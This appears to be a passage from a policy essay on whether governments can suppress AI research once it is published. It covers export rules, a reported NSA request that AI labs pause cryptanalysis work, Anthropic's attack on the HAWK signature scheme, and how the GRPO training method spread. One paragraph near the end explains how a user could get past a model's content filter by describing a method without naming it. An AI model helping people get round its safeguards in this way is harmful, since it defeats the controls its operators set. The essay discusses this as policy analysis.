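China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases. The draft would control the deployment of restricted models overseas but let foreigners use Chinese models through websites and apps. Lutnick's order, by contrast, had stopped foreigners from using models that never left Anthropic's servers.

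The Chinese exemption also seems narrower than the American one. The draft offers simplified licensing for open-source exports, which implies that a developer may still need permission to release a listed technology for the first time. Under the US rules, publishing a technology is enough to exempt it. If the final Chinese rules keep this distinction, Beijing will have a chance to stop a sensitive method before its release, which Washington cannot do under its export regulations. Neither government would be able to control the method after its release.

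European countries follow the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among the United States and other exporting states on which military and dual-use items to control. Its rules generally exempt information "in the public domain" and "basic scientific research", according to SIPRI. The European Union's dual-use regulation includes the same exemptions. A published AI method is therefore outside ordinary export controls in Europe as well.

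### Could a government repeal the exemption?

The United States could easily take the first steps toward narrowing the exclusion for published technology. The exclusion is part of a regulation that, by its own terms, describes only how far the government has chosen to use its legal authority, not how far that authority extends. The Commerce Department could add a paragraph on AI training methods, as it did for computer files used to make guns.

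Adding one paragraph to the export regulations would not be enough to control a published AI method. The regulations separately exclude fundamental research, university courses, published patent applications and printed books and periodicals. If Commerce removed only the exclusion for published technology, an author could still print the method in a journal, much as PGP's supporters printed its source code in books, and a professor could still teach it to foreign students. Commerce would have to change each of these exclusions, and each change would affect many people who have nothing to do with frontier AI.

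The 2018 act would require the department to justify a control on an emerging technology by considering how far the technology has developed abroad, how the control would affect American research, and whether it would limit the technology's spread. A control on a method that foreign laboratories have already downloaded would be hard to justify on any of these grounds. However, Cremean expects courts to defer to the government's export decisions, so a poor justification might survive if free speech were not involved.

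Controlling research papers would raise a free speech issue, because the department's defence of the gun-file exception, that such files are functional, would not fit them. According to the Harvard essay, the published exclusion reflects First Amendment values. If that is right, repealing it would inconvenience publishers but leave their constitutional rights intact, and a licensing requirement for papers would face the usual presumption against prior restraints.

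A publisher might still wait years for a court decision. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit (2020) dismissed a constitutional challenge to the State Department's arms-export licensing because the plaintiff, Stagg, did not need a licence for what it planned to do. Daniel Bernstein fought the encryption rules for eight years without getting a final ruling on them. Most researchers would lack the money and patience for such a case, so repealing the exclusion could discourage American authors for a long time even if the repeal's legality was doubtful.

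Other countries would have little reason to cooperate. Their own exemptions would still apply, so a server in Europe could lawfully carry a paper that an American needed a licence to send there. The United States could try to extend its control abroad, because its regulations already cover foreign technology that draws more than a set share of its value, 25 percent for most destinations, from controlled American technology. But there is no obvious way to calculate what share of a French or Japanese model's value comes from one American paper. Allies would probably object too. The European Commission had already warned during the Anthropic dispute that controls "should not be discriminatory", according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

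If the method came from a foreign laboratory, the United States could control copies on its own territory but not the original. American researchers would then need permission to send the paper abroad, even though people there could already read it.

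## The NSA's 2026 request to pause AI code-breaking research

The US government has more influence over results that a company has not yet published. In the autumn of 2026, the NSA reportedly asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to pause research that uses AI models to search for weaknesses in encryption. The agency did not reply when Reuters asked about the request in early December, so the public account comes from a few official statements and a larger number of anonymous ones.

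### What the government and the companies have confirmed

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both had been testing unreleased models "in recent months". The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so fixing a program's code will not remove them, and users have to switch to a different algorithm. The companies had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

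Three days earlier, the NSA and two other federal agencies had announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but they wanted a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Eight large technology companies endorsed the advice the same day. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) quotes the cryptographer Edoardo Persichetti, who called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare".

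Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, supported the central claim. Its chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said, "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid", as Constantin reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (2026). Neither the agencies nor the companies mentioned a pause in these statements.

### What rests on unnamed sources

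Almost everything known about the pause comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously. The *New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause this research and to confine any further work to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency (Faisal, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, 2026). Reuters, citing two sources, then reported that the NSA had also asked Google (Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). The table combines these reports with the official statements.

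| Date in 2026 | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Summer | The administration and the AI companies discuss encryption in private | Unnamed sources |
| October | Anthropic pauses its cryptography research | One unnamed source |
| November | Google brings its own close to a standstill | Unnamed sources |
| 30 November | The Information, a news site, reports a pause at OpenAI | Press report |
| 2 December | The NSA and two other agencies issue their warning | On the record |
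| 3 December | The *New York Times* reports that the NSA asked for the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic | Unnamed sources |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI confirm that they found the weaknesses | On the record |
| 6 December | Reuters reports the pause at Google and the NSA's draft rules | Unnamed sources |

The anonymous accounts differ on whether all three companies paused. Reuters' sources said they had, while VandeHei reported that it was unclear. He also reported that Google had made less of the worrying progress than the other two. None of the companies had broken the encryption, but they had told the government that they plausibly could with enough compute.

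Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came closest to confirming the request. In a 6 December podcast, he called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide how companies conduct it.

The pause may be narrower than reported. Anthropic had supposedly been on hold since October, but on 30 November it published research on lattices, the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards. The Hacker News' *Claude AI Finds Quantum Attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA Math* (2026) describes an attack that is far from practical and leaves the standards secure. The companies say this work is unrelated to the weaknesses they are withholding. Anthropic may have finished it before October, or the request may not have covered it.

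### The draft rules and their legal basis

According to Reuters' sources, the NSA has shown the companies proposed rules that would go further than a pause by requiring people in the AI industry to have a US security clearance for sensitive cryptographic work. Companies normally need cleared staff for sensitive government work, and officials have rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science.

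The rules would also limit how far commercial customers, including those with no contact with the NSA, can use AI models to look for weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat* (2026) warns that academics would lose access to AI tools for encryption research. Part of this restriction is already company policy, since Anthropic and OpenAI say they are strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

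Another proposal would let the NSA see any significant finding first. The agency had a similar arrangement with cryptographers in the 1980s, but authors could decline to send a paper or ignore the agency's advice.

Nobody has publicly identified a law authorizing the request or the proposed rules. Reuters could not establish whether the NSA intends the rules as formal requirements, how the government would impose them, or which agency would enforce them. On 8 December, Democracy Now! still described the legal authority as unclear.

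The powers that governments used in earlier cases are poorly suited to this one. A secrecy order requires a patent application, and Restricted Data covers nuclear weapons but not codes. Export controls are more relevant because they can apply when a company shares a confidential method with foreign staff, but they would not stop American employees from doing the research in the United States.

The companies had reasons to cooperate even without a law requiring it. In June the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models within hours. VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime". A company that wants to release its next model without trouble would hesitate to refuse a request about one line of research.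 Xerox was in a similar position in 1989, when it held back Ralph Merkle's paper while doing business with the government.

The companies may also have agreed at least partly with the request. Altman's remarks suggest that he did. The companies are less enthusiastic in their joint statement, where they cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

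### The published attack on HAWK

Four months before the NSA's warning, Anthropic openly published an attack on HAWK, a method for making digital signatures. A digital signature lets the recipient of a file check who sent it and whether anyone has altered it. HAWK was one of nine third-round candidates in a competition run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to choose additional signature standards that can withstand quantum computers.

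HAWK's security depends on disguising a simple grid of points, which mathematicians call a lattice. In two dimensions, combinations of the steps (1, 0) and (0, 1) reach every point with whole-number coordinates. The steps (2, 1) and (1, 1) reach the same points but make the grid look more complicated, especially to someone who knows only the steps' lengths and the angle between them. HAWK's public key gives this kind of information about a grid with hundreds of dimensions or more. An attacker has to recover the private key, which is a set of steps. This is easy in two dimensions, but nobody knows a fast way to do it in hundreds.

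Van Gent and Pulles had already published a possible route to an attack in *HAWK* (2025). They showed that an attacker who knew a certain kind of symmetry in the grid could solve a problem half the size. They did not know of a symmetry that would work against HAWK itself. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how its model Claude Mythos Preview found one. The work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The researcher in charge was not an expert on lattices and mostly gave advice on managing the project.

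HAWK-256 is a small version of HAWK meant as a target for code-breakers. The attack cut the expected work of recovering a HAWK-256 key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a reduction by a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) reports an expected running time of three hours and 42 minutes on a single large server. The two versions intended for real use remained impractical to attack, but they were much weaker than their designers had thought.

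Anthropic sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June and gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners. It published the attack on 28 July, with working code for HAWK-256 only. The designers confirmed the result and withdrew HAWK from the competition the next day. Doubling the key size would have restored HAWK's security but made it too inefficient to compete.

Open publication also helped people who design other schemes. *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026), posted in a public archive in August, gives the full argument and identifies a family of related constructions that the attack does not affect. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, told Leiden University that the team could now take the time to understand the ideas properly (*AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers*, 2026).

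The decision to publish was fairly easy because nobody depended on HAWK. In its July post, Anthropic asked what researchers should do if a model found a weakness that immediately affected systems in use. It thought universities, governments and industry would have to answer this together. The discoveries behind the December warning came before they had agreed on an answer.

### Time to replace vulnerable systems

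A weakness in widely used cryptography takes much longer to deal with than one in an experimental scheme. Anthropic and OpenAI know exactly what is wrong, have skilled engineers and are treating the matter as urgent, but they still expect moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography to take until the first half of 2027. They had originally planned to finish several years from now. Hospitals, banks and small businesses will probably take longer. If the companies published their methods now, attackers could study them throughout that period.

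Delay is especially useful here because the danger shrinks as organisations replace the old algorithms. Once a bank has changed its encryption, an attack on the old method no longer threatens its new messages. Old messages are harder to protect. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the NSA's release, which warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. An AI training method is different because there is no vulnerable system to replace. A government that delays its publication by a year gains that time, but the method is just as useful to a rival afterwards.

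Intelligence officials also feared that China could steal the companies' work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption, according to VandeHei. He points out that the companies are responsible for policing their own security. A pause limits how many new attacks could be stolen, but it does not protect those already on the companies' servers. Anthropic and OpenAI say they have restricted access and tightened security around their most capable models.

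The reported pause applies to research on cryptography, and no report mentions a halt to training models that are good at mathematics. The companies' models therefore presumably keep getting better at finding cryptographic weaknesses, even if nobody uses them for that. Someone who stole one of these models' weights could continue the search without the original researchers.

### Foreign competitors and uninformed defenders

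Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, expects the NSA's effort to fail because foreign AI companies can do the research even if American ones pause it. He told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that by some estimates China's models are only 90 days behind American ones. By those figures, the pause had used up about two thirds of the American lead in this kind of research. The calculation is rough, because the 90 days refers to models in general and the source may have wanted the pause to end. A Chinese laboratory would also have to think to look in the right place.

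The NSA can hardly tell defenders which encryption methods to drop without also giving attackers an idea of where to search. Its 2 December guidance told operators to find and remove several methods, including some that websites commonly use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes how outsiders read the guidance for clues. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the list that the hidden discovery may be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves, a common alternative to RSA, and that it may need no quantum computer. Bruce Schneier heard from a source that one such curve, P-256, was "broken", a word that cryptographers use even when an attack is still impractical. Both could be mistaken.

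In a short statement on 3 December, NIST told organisations to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography but did not name any affected algorithms. Soghoian understands that the experts who know the details have promised to keep them secret. An organisation with hundreds of systems therefore cannot tell which to replace first. He fears that a rushed replacement will cost more than a planned one and may take down important systems.

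Secrecy also reduces the number of people who can check a result. Alongside the HAWK attack, Anthropic published an improved attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Anthropic's model devised the attack in about a week, but two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. If only people with security clearances may see such results, checking will probably take longer.

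The replacement algorithms need testing as well. During NIST's earlier competition, researchers found that SIKE, one of the candidates, could be broken in an hour on a laptop. The standards NIST chose have survived years of attempts to break them. But if researchers stop using the strongest AI models to look for weaknesses in cryptography altogether, organisations will move to the new algorithms with less evidence that they are sound.

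A clearance requirement would exclude many of the people best able to help. One of Reuters' two sources said that some cryptographers from other countries could have their own work classified and lose the right to read it. George Davida could still read his own report under his 1978 secrecy order. The HAWK attack shows how international the field is, since Ducas, van Gent and Pulles all work or have worked in the Netherlands. AI companies would have to seek exemptions for their foreign experts or give the work to Americans.

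Giving the NSA a first look also creates the risk that it will keep a weakness secret and exploit it, since the agency breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones. The government has a procedure for deciding whether to disclose security flaws that its agencies find, but Soghoian considers it biased towards secrecy and doubts that it even covers mathematical attacks. Castro recalls that the NSA secretly influenced a NIST standard for generating cryptographic keys, and that NIST withdrew the standard after the scandal. There is no public evidence that the NSA knew of the new weaknesses before the companies reported them. Its decision to issue a warning also counts against the suspicion that it wanted to exploit them for as long as possible.

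Cryptographers have started to organise an alternative. GeekRadar's *Why 21 cryptographers put their names on a disclosure group* (2026) describes the Cryptography Incident Review Group, which advises researchers on how to disclose an advance and inform the people it affects. By 4 December the group had assessed Anthropic's lattice papers and found no threat to cryptography in use. It cannot assess the withheld findings unless someone shares them.

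The public evidence supports withholding particular attacks for a limited time more strongly than it supports stopping the research. Keeping the details secret gives defenders time to change their systems and does them relatively little harm if they know which algorithms to replace. A pause also prevents the companies from finding the next weakness before someone else does.

### What the separate discoveries reveal about rediscovery

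Anthropic and OpenAI separately discovered serious weaknesses in widely used cryptography in 2026, so at least two organisations were capable of finding such weaknesses. If only one of them had found any, its managers might have hoped to keep the knowledge secret for years, as GCHQ hoped to do with public-key cryptography. With two discoverers, that hope would have been unrealistic.

It is much harder to say how soon a third organisation would succeed. Anthropic and OpenAI build similar models, use large amounts of the same kind of hardware and recruit from the same small pool of researchers, so their success is weak evidence about what a laboratory with weaker models or fewer chips could do. GCHQ's secret was a better test in this respect, because the academics who rediscovered it had started from a different problem. The companies have also not disclosed whether they found the same weakness,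 or how much time separated their discoveries. That gap would be the best available measure of how long one company could have kept the secret.

More is known about HAWK, where rediscovery was very quick. A researcher using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 produced a separate attack with a different mathematical approach. It was weaker than Anthropic's, but the draft was dated 17 July, 11 days before Anthropic published, according to the newsletter qtonicquantum. Leiden University reports that a person reached similar results to Anthropic's model later that week, although Anthropic's paper may already have been public by then. Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues (2026) proposed an even faster attack in *Cryptanalysis of HAWK*, but it depends on four unproven assumptions.

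The attack on HAWK was probably easy to rediscover. The scheme dated only from 2022, and Ducas said that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. Van Gent thought that only one modest step had been missing. RSA and elliptic curves have survived decades of study, and no published paper is known to have come as close to breaking them. A rival might therefore need much longer to find the withheld weaknesses than other researchers needed for HAWK. Exploiting them might also take a great deal of compute, if the companies are right.

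## Testing the legal tools on a simple, widely copied AI technique

Only a few people know the cryptographic attacks that Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding. By contrast, the whole field knew within days about a training method that the Chinese company DeepSeek published in January 2025. DeepSeek used it to train R1, a model that works through problems step by step before it answers. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) dates the release to 20 January and notes that R1's licence lets anyone use the weights and build on them. No government is known to have tried to recall the method. The method is a good test of the available legal powers because it is simple and useful, and because other researchers left a dated public record of how they copied it.

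### How the method works

DeepSeek trained R1 by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The core rule is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each question the model writes a group of answers, and each answer receives an "advantage" that compares it with the rest of the group:

advantage = (score − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

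The standard deviation measures how widely the scores vary. Suppose a model answers "What is 17 × 24?" four times, giving 408, 398, 418 and 408. The correct answer is 408, so a program that gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one scores them 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5. Every score is 0.5 away from the mean, so the standard deviation is 0.5 and the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training then adjusts the weights to make the first and last answers, including the reasoning that led to them, more likely and the other two less likely.

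If all four answers had been right, none would have been better than the others, and the model would have learned nothing from the question. A rare right answer has a large effect. When one answer in 16 is right, its advantage is about +3.9, while each wrong answer gets about −0.26. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this as a bias, because questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong receive extra weight.

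An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), normally trains a second network, called a critic, to predict how well an answer will score. GRPO instead compares each answer's score with those of the rest of the group, so it doesn't need to train or store a critic. The full formula also limits how much the model can change in one step and penalises it for drifting too far from a reference version.

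The company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes a first model, R1-Zero, that learned to reason by this method alone. Training ran for 10,400 steps, and at each step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. The scoring was simple too. A program compared mathematics answers with the known results, ran code against test cases, and checked that the model had set out its reasoning in the required format. On the 2024 AIME, an American high school mathematics competition, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. R1 itself went through several further stages, partly to make its reasoning easier to read.

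DeepSeek estimates that this training cost $294,000, assuming each chip rents for $2 an hour. That excludes the cost of training the underlying model, DeepSeek-V3, which was reportedly about $5.6 million.

DeepSeek introduced GRPO in 2024 in a paper on DeepSeekMath, a mathematics model. The R1 paper, published in January 2025, added evidence that the rule worked on a very large model with simple automatic scoring. A government that tried to withdraw the formula at that point would have been acting many months after it became public.

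### How quickly others reproduced it

In *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, a survey of replications, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) point out that DeepSeek did not release its training data or all of its settings. Other researchers had to fill the gaps themselves and started at once.

By 30 January a group at the University of California, Berkeley, had reproduced R1-Zero's training on two narrow tasks, multiplication and the number puzzle from the game show *Countdown*. According to *TinyZero* (Pan, 2025), a small model with 3 billion weights learned on its own to search for solutions and check them, and anyone could repeat the experiment for less than $30. The experiment showed that a student could get the method to work on a tiny budget. The Independent's *DeepSeek AI replicated for just $30 using Countdown game* exaggerates the result, since a model that solves number puzzles is a long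 way from a general chatbot.

On 10 February Luo, Tan and colleagues released DeepScaleR, which applied GRPO to the smallest model in the R1 family. For about $4,500 they raised its AIME accuracy from 28.8 to 43.1 percent, slightly above OpenAI's o1-preview at 40 percent. They started from weights that DeepSeek had released openly, so their success depended on those weights as well as the paper.

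*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (March 2025) reports using plain PPO, an older method than GRPO, to outscore a 32-billion-weight model that DeepSeek had trained in the same way as R1-Zero. It started from the same point as DeepSeek's model and took a tenth of the training steps. Even a perfectly enforced ban on GRPO would have left PPO available, and both methods can use the more important idea, which was to reward a model for answers that a program can check.

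The most ambitious effort, Open R1, came from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. It had begun by 28 January, when SiliconANGLE published *Hugging Face wants to reverse-engineer DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model* (2025). Hugging Face's *Open R1* (2025) lists three steps and marks only the first as complete, on 26 May. That step produced a 7-billion-weight model that scored 52.7 percent on the AIME, against 51.3 for DeepSeek's equivalent, but lower than DeepSeek's on another mathematics test.

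Hugging Face completed this step by training on R1's answers, without any reinforcement learning. Several projects in Zhang and colleagues' survey did the same. One of them, Light-R1, used fewer than 80,000 worked answers to train a 32-billion-weight model. The model scored 73.0 percent on the AIME, compared with 72.6 percent for DeepSeek's own model of that size. Developers therefore reproduced R1's abilities by using its answers as well as the published method.

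None of these projects trained a model as large as R1, which has 671 billion weights. They are good evidence that the method spread fast and worked cheaply on small models, but weaker evidence of how soon a rival could have matched R1 at full size.

By 2026 the method had become ordinary. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes R1's training as the de facto reference for using reinforcement learning to teach models to reason. Researchers were also modifying GRPO, with *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) adapting it for models that use software tools and *OR Else* (2026) replacing the part of the formula that limits each step. Hugging Face's January retrospective, *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”* (2026), traces much of the previous year's progress to R1's release. Hugging Face benefits from interest in open models, but the technical papers support its view of R1's influence.

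### Six tools, one week after publication

If the US government had decided on 27 January 2025, a week after the release, that the method was too dangerous to remain public, it would have had six main tools.

| Tool | Whom it could bind | Whom it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy order | A US patent applicant, and others who know of the order | Everyone who read the paper and knew of no order |
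| Injunction | The defendants and people acting for them | All other readers and, in practice, DeepSeek |
| Classification | Under a new law, people in the United States | Readers and authors abroad |
| Export control | Americans who send the method abroad, if the government first changed its rules | Foreigners who get it from China, and Americans who use it at home |
| Copyright notice | Websites that host copied text or code | Anyone who explains the method in new words |
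| Pressure on websites | Hosts and search engines that choose to comply | Foreign hosts and private copies |

The first three tools work best before publication. A secrecy order requires a US patent application, and even if DeepSeek had filed one, the order would have forbidden it to disclose a technique it had already published. The government would have needed a law to support an injunction. In the hydrogen bomb case it relied on the Atomic Energy Act, but no similar law covers AI. Mark and Scher also find no existing authority to classify AI research.

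DeepSeek is based in Hangzhou and had little reason to obey an American judge. A court could have enforced an order against an American author much more easily, but silencing one after a week would have had almost no effect on the people who had already read the paper.

US courts might give a Chinese company abroad no free speech protection, but the First Amendment also protects people who want to receive information. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask in writing before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. Mark and Scher cite the case when they discuss text written by AI models, but it fits a foreign research paper more closely. An American student who wanted to read about GRPO could argue that a ban violated the student's own First Amendment rights, even if DeepSeek had none.

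Export controls exclude published technology, and they would have pointed in the wrong direction anyway, since the method came from China.

A ban on imports would fit the case better, and Senator Josh Hawley proposed something close to it. On 29 January 2025, nine days after R1's release, he introduced a bill to prohibit imports of AI technology and research from China, as well as exports to it. Inside Global Tech (2025), a legal blog, noted that the bill had no cosponsors and no House companion. A bill tracker, wtfvote.us' *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025), lists no action after the bill's referral to committee on the day Hawley introduced it. Hawley wanted to separate the two countries' AI industries, not to recall one method. Even if Congress had passed the bill within a week, it would have come too late to stop the first American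 replications, and it would have raised the same question about readers' rights.

Copyright would not have helped the government. Only a work's owner or the owner's agent can send a takedown notice, and the owner here was DeepSeek, which had invited people to use its model. Copyright also does not cover the method, so a programmer who understands GRPO can write its core rule in a few lines of new code.

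The remaining option is to pressure the websites that researchers use most. These include arXiv (where most AI papers first appear), the code host GitHub, and the main search engines. All are American and might agree to a request, as Thingiverse and Mega did when they removed gun files without a court order. But the government would have to be careful how it asked, because the Supreme Court held in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech on their behalf. The line between persuasion and coercion is often unclear, and a website with large government contracts might comply before finding out whether the request was lawful.

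Cooperation from these sites would have inconvenienced small teams, which rely on free, ready-made programs such as the GRPO training script in Open R1. Without such programs, a beginner might have lost days or weeks. An AI company's engineers would hardly have noticed, because they could write their own and had probably read the paper in its first week. The burden would have fallen mostly on American students and start-ups, while researchers in China carried on as before.

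### The odds of removing every copy

Suppose 500 copies of a file exist and the government has a 99 percent chance of removing each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of removing every copy is 0.99 to the power 500, or about 0.7 percent. On average, five copies remain, and any of them can be copied hundreds of times. At the same success rate, the chance of complete removal falls below one half once there are 69 copies. To have an even chance of removing all 500, the government would need a 99.86 percent chance of removing each one.

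Real copies are seldom independent. If all 500 were on a single website with a 99 percent chance of complying with a request, the chance of removing them all would be 99 percent. If they were spread over five such websites, it would be about 95 percent. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that after the Claude Code leak of 2026, GitHub disabled an entire network of more than 8,100 linked copies at once, because Anthropic had claimed that most of them infringed its copyright as much as the original did. The takedown also disabled many legitimate projects. Within hours Anthropic narrowed its request to one repository and 96 copies, according to Jenkins.

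An average success rate can also hide a few copies that are hard to remove. If websites are certain to remove 490 of the 500 copies, and each of the other ten, on private disks or foreign servers, has an even chance of removal, the average is still 99 percent. But the chance that none survives drops to one in 1,024. Such copies turn up in unlikely places. On 30 January 2025, for example, someone saved the description of TinyZero to a German institute's server, where an American official would have had no reason to look.

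The number of copies also grows beyond 500 while the government works. The demands to remove the AACS disc key and the court order against gun files both prompted people to post more copies.

The calculation also leaves out other people's descriptions of the method. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (March 2025) explained how DeepSeek trained R1-Zero and R1. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) prints the GRPO formula in an appendix, as background to a different question. A search for copies of DeepSeek's paper would find neither. To remove the method itself, a government would have to go through much of the research literature on AI reasoning since 2025.

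### The case for and against classifying AI research

A government that failed to recall one method might want a law in place before the next one is published. Mark and Scher consider what would happen if Congress passed a law, modeled on the Atomic Energy Act, that let an agency classify AI research. They expect the First Amendment to protect university research, because courts have long defended academic freedom. It would probably protect company research too, though perhaps less strongly.

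Classifying research would not by itself restrain publication. The Pentagon Papers were classified when the *New York Times* obtained them, and the restraint began only when the government went to court. An agency that used its classification power to forbid publication would impose a classic prior restraint and would have to meet Justice Stewart's 1971 test of direct, immediate and irreparable damage.

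Mark and Scher think the government could meet this test only with hard evidence of danger. Their one example of the government succeeding is the hydrogen bomb case, where nobody doubted what the weapon could do. Writing in September 2025, they saw no comparable demonstration of AI's destructive power. They also found no clear precedent for restraining speech because of a speculative risk, even one to human survival.

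They add that Congress would have to grant the power in plain terms. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic or political importance. The Defense Production Act, which President Biden invoked in his 2023 order on AI, would be a poor substitute because Congress designed it to secure supplies, not to restrict information.

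The agency would also need to act quickly. Under ordinary procedures, White House review of a draft rule can take up to 90 days, public comment another 30 to 60, and review of the final rule up to 90 more. Together these could take as long as eight months, not counting the time to write the rule. Open R1 finished its first step in about four months. Mark and Scher therefore want Congress to exempt AI rules from much of this process.

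Supporters of classification could cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid even training in peaceful conflict resolution for designated terrorist groups, without proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher use the case to defend licences for releasing models, where they expect an easier legal test. It gives weaker support for classifying papers, because the ban applied to help given to particular groups and left people free to speak independently on the same subjects. Publishing a paper is closer to such independent speech.

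GRPO shows how hard the 1971 test would be to meet. A reader of the R1 paper gains only knowledge until they find a suitable model, collect problems with known answers, pay for chips and train successfully. The usual result is a model that is better at mathematics and programming. Someone might later use that model to do harm, but a judge would struggle to call the harm direct or immediate.

Congress would also have trouble defining what to classify. The Atomic Energy Act can name atomic weapons and the materials that go into them, but GRPO's central calculation, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, is taught in introductory statistics courses. A definition broad enough to catch GRPO in advance might cover most research on training AI models, while a list of known dangerous methods would miss new ones.

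Enforcement would raise further problems. Prosecutors sometimes drop cases over leaks because a public trial could reveal more secrets. Security clearances and the threat of prison did not stop Jack Teixeira, who pleaded guilty to sharing top secret documents that circulated in online chat rooms in 2023. Mark and Scher acknowledge that computing hardware is much easier to obtain than nuclear material, so controls on AI would have to rely more on secrecy. They see this as a reason for a robust classification scheme, but it also suggests that any leak would have serious consequences.

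Their argument is more persuasive for a narrow finding that is still secret and could be used directly to cause damage. The withheld attacks on widely used cryptography may be the best example so far. The government could tell a judge, in a closed hearing, which systems an attack threatens and how long it will take to replace them. It could not be that specific about a general training method, and if people had already been copying the method freely for a week, it would also have to explain what a ban could still prevent.

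### AI systems that already know the method

A published method can also survive in AI models, which learn from published text. A large model trained on public text since 2025 has almost certainly learned from many descriptions of GRPO, and a capable one can explain the rule or write a program for it on request. DeepSeek-V3's training data ran to July 2024, several months after the DeepSeekMath paper appeared, so it may have included the method before DeepSeek used it to train R1.

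A company that runs a model as a service could filter its answers, and the June 2026 order to Anthropic showed that the US government can put great pressure on such a company. But a user could easily get around a filter for GRPO by leaving out the name and asking for a program that scores several answers and compares each score with the average. A filter that refused this request would also refuse ordinary help with statistics. Once a developer has released a model's weights, people can run it without any filter.

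AI tools also make it easy to produce new versions of existing code. After the Claude Code leak, a programmer used them to rewrite the program in other languages, and the rewrites stayed available despite the takedowns, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times*. Jenkins notes that the legal status of one such rewrite, Claw-Code, is still untested.

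It is harder to judge whether an AI system could rediscover a method it had never seen. GRPO looks easy in hindsight. A capable model asked how to train without a critic might well suggest comparing answers within a group, along with many other ideas that would not work. A researcher with AI help quickly found a second attack on HAWK, but earlier attacks had already come close, and a mathematical attack usually takes fewer resources to check than a training method.

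Finding out which suggestions work on a large model takes chips and time. DeepSeek tried its approach on a model with 30 billion weights before training R1-Zero on 512 chips for 198 hours. A laboratory whose AI system proposed GRPO without having seen the R1 paper would need to run similar experiments, without knowing whether they would succeed.

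## What a government can still control after publication

A government that cannot withdraw a paper on a new AI method can still try to restrict the chips, data and skilled staff that a laboratory needs to use the method, as well as the engineering details that papers often leave out. Controls on plutonium and enriched uranium similarly limited who could build a hydrogen bomb. A laboratory can skip much of the work only if someone else has already applied the method and released the trained weights.

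### Chips

AI chips are the easiest of these to control because they are expensive and specialised, and have to be manufactured and shipped. Only dozens of factories make the most advanced ones, according to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025). The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent Nvidia chips in data centres abroad.

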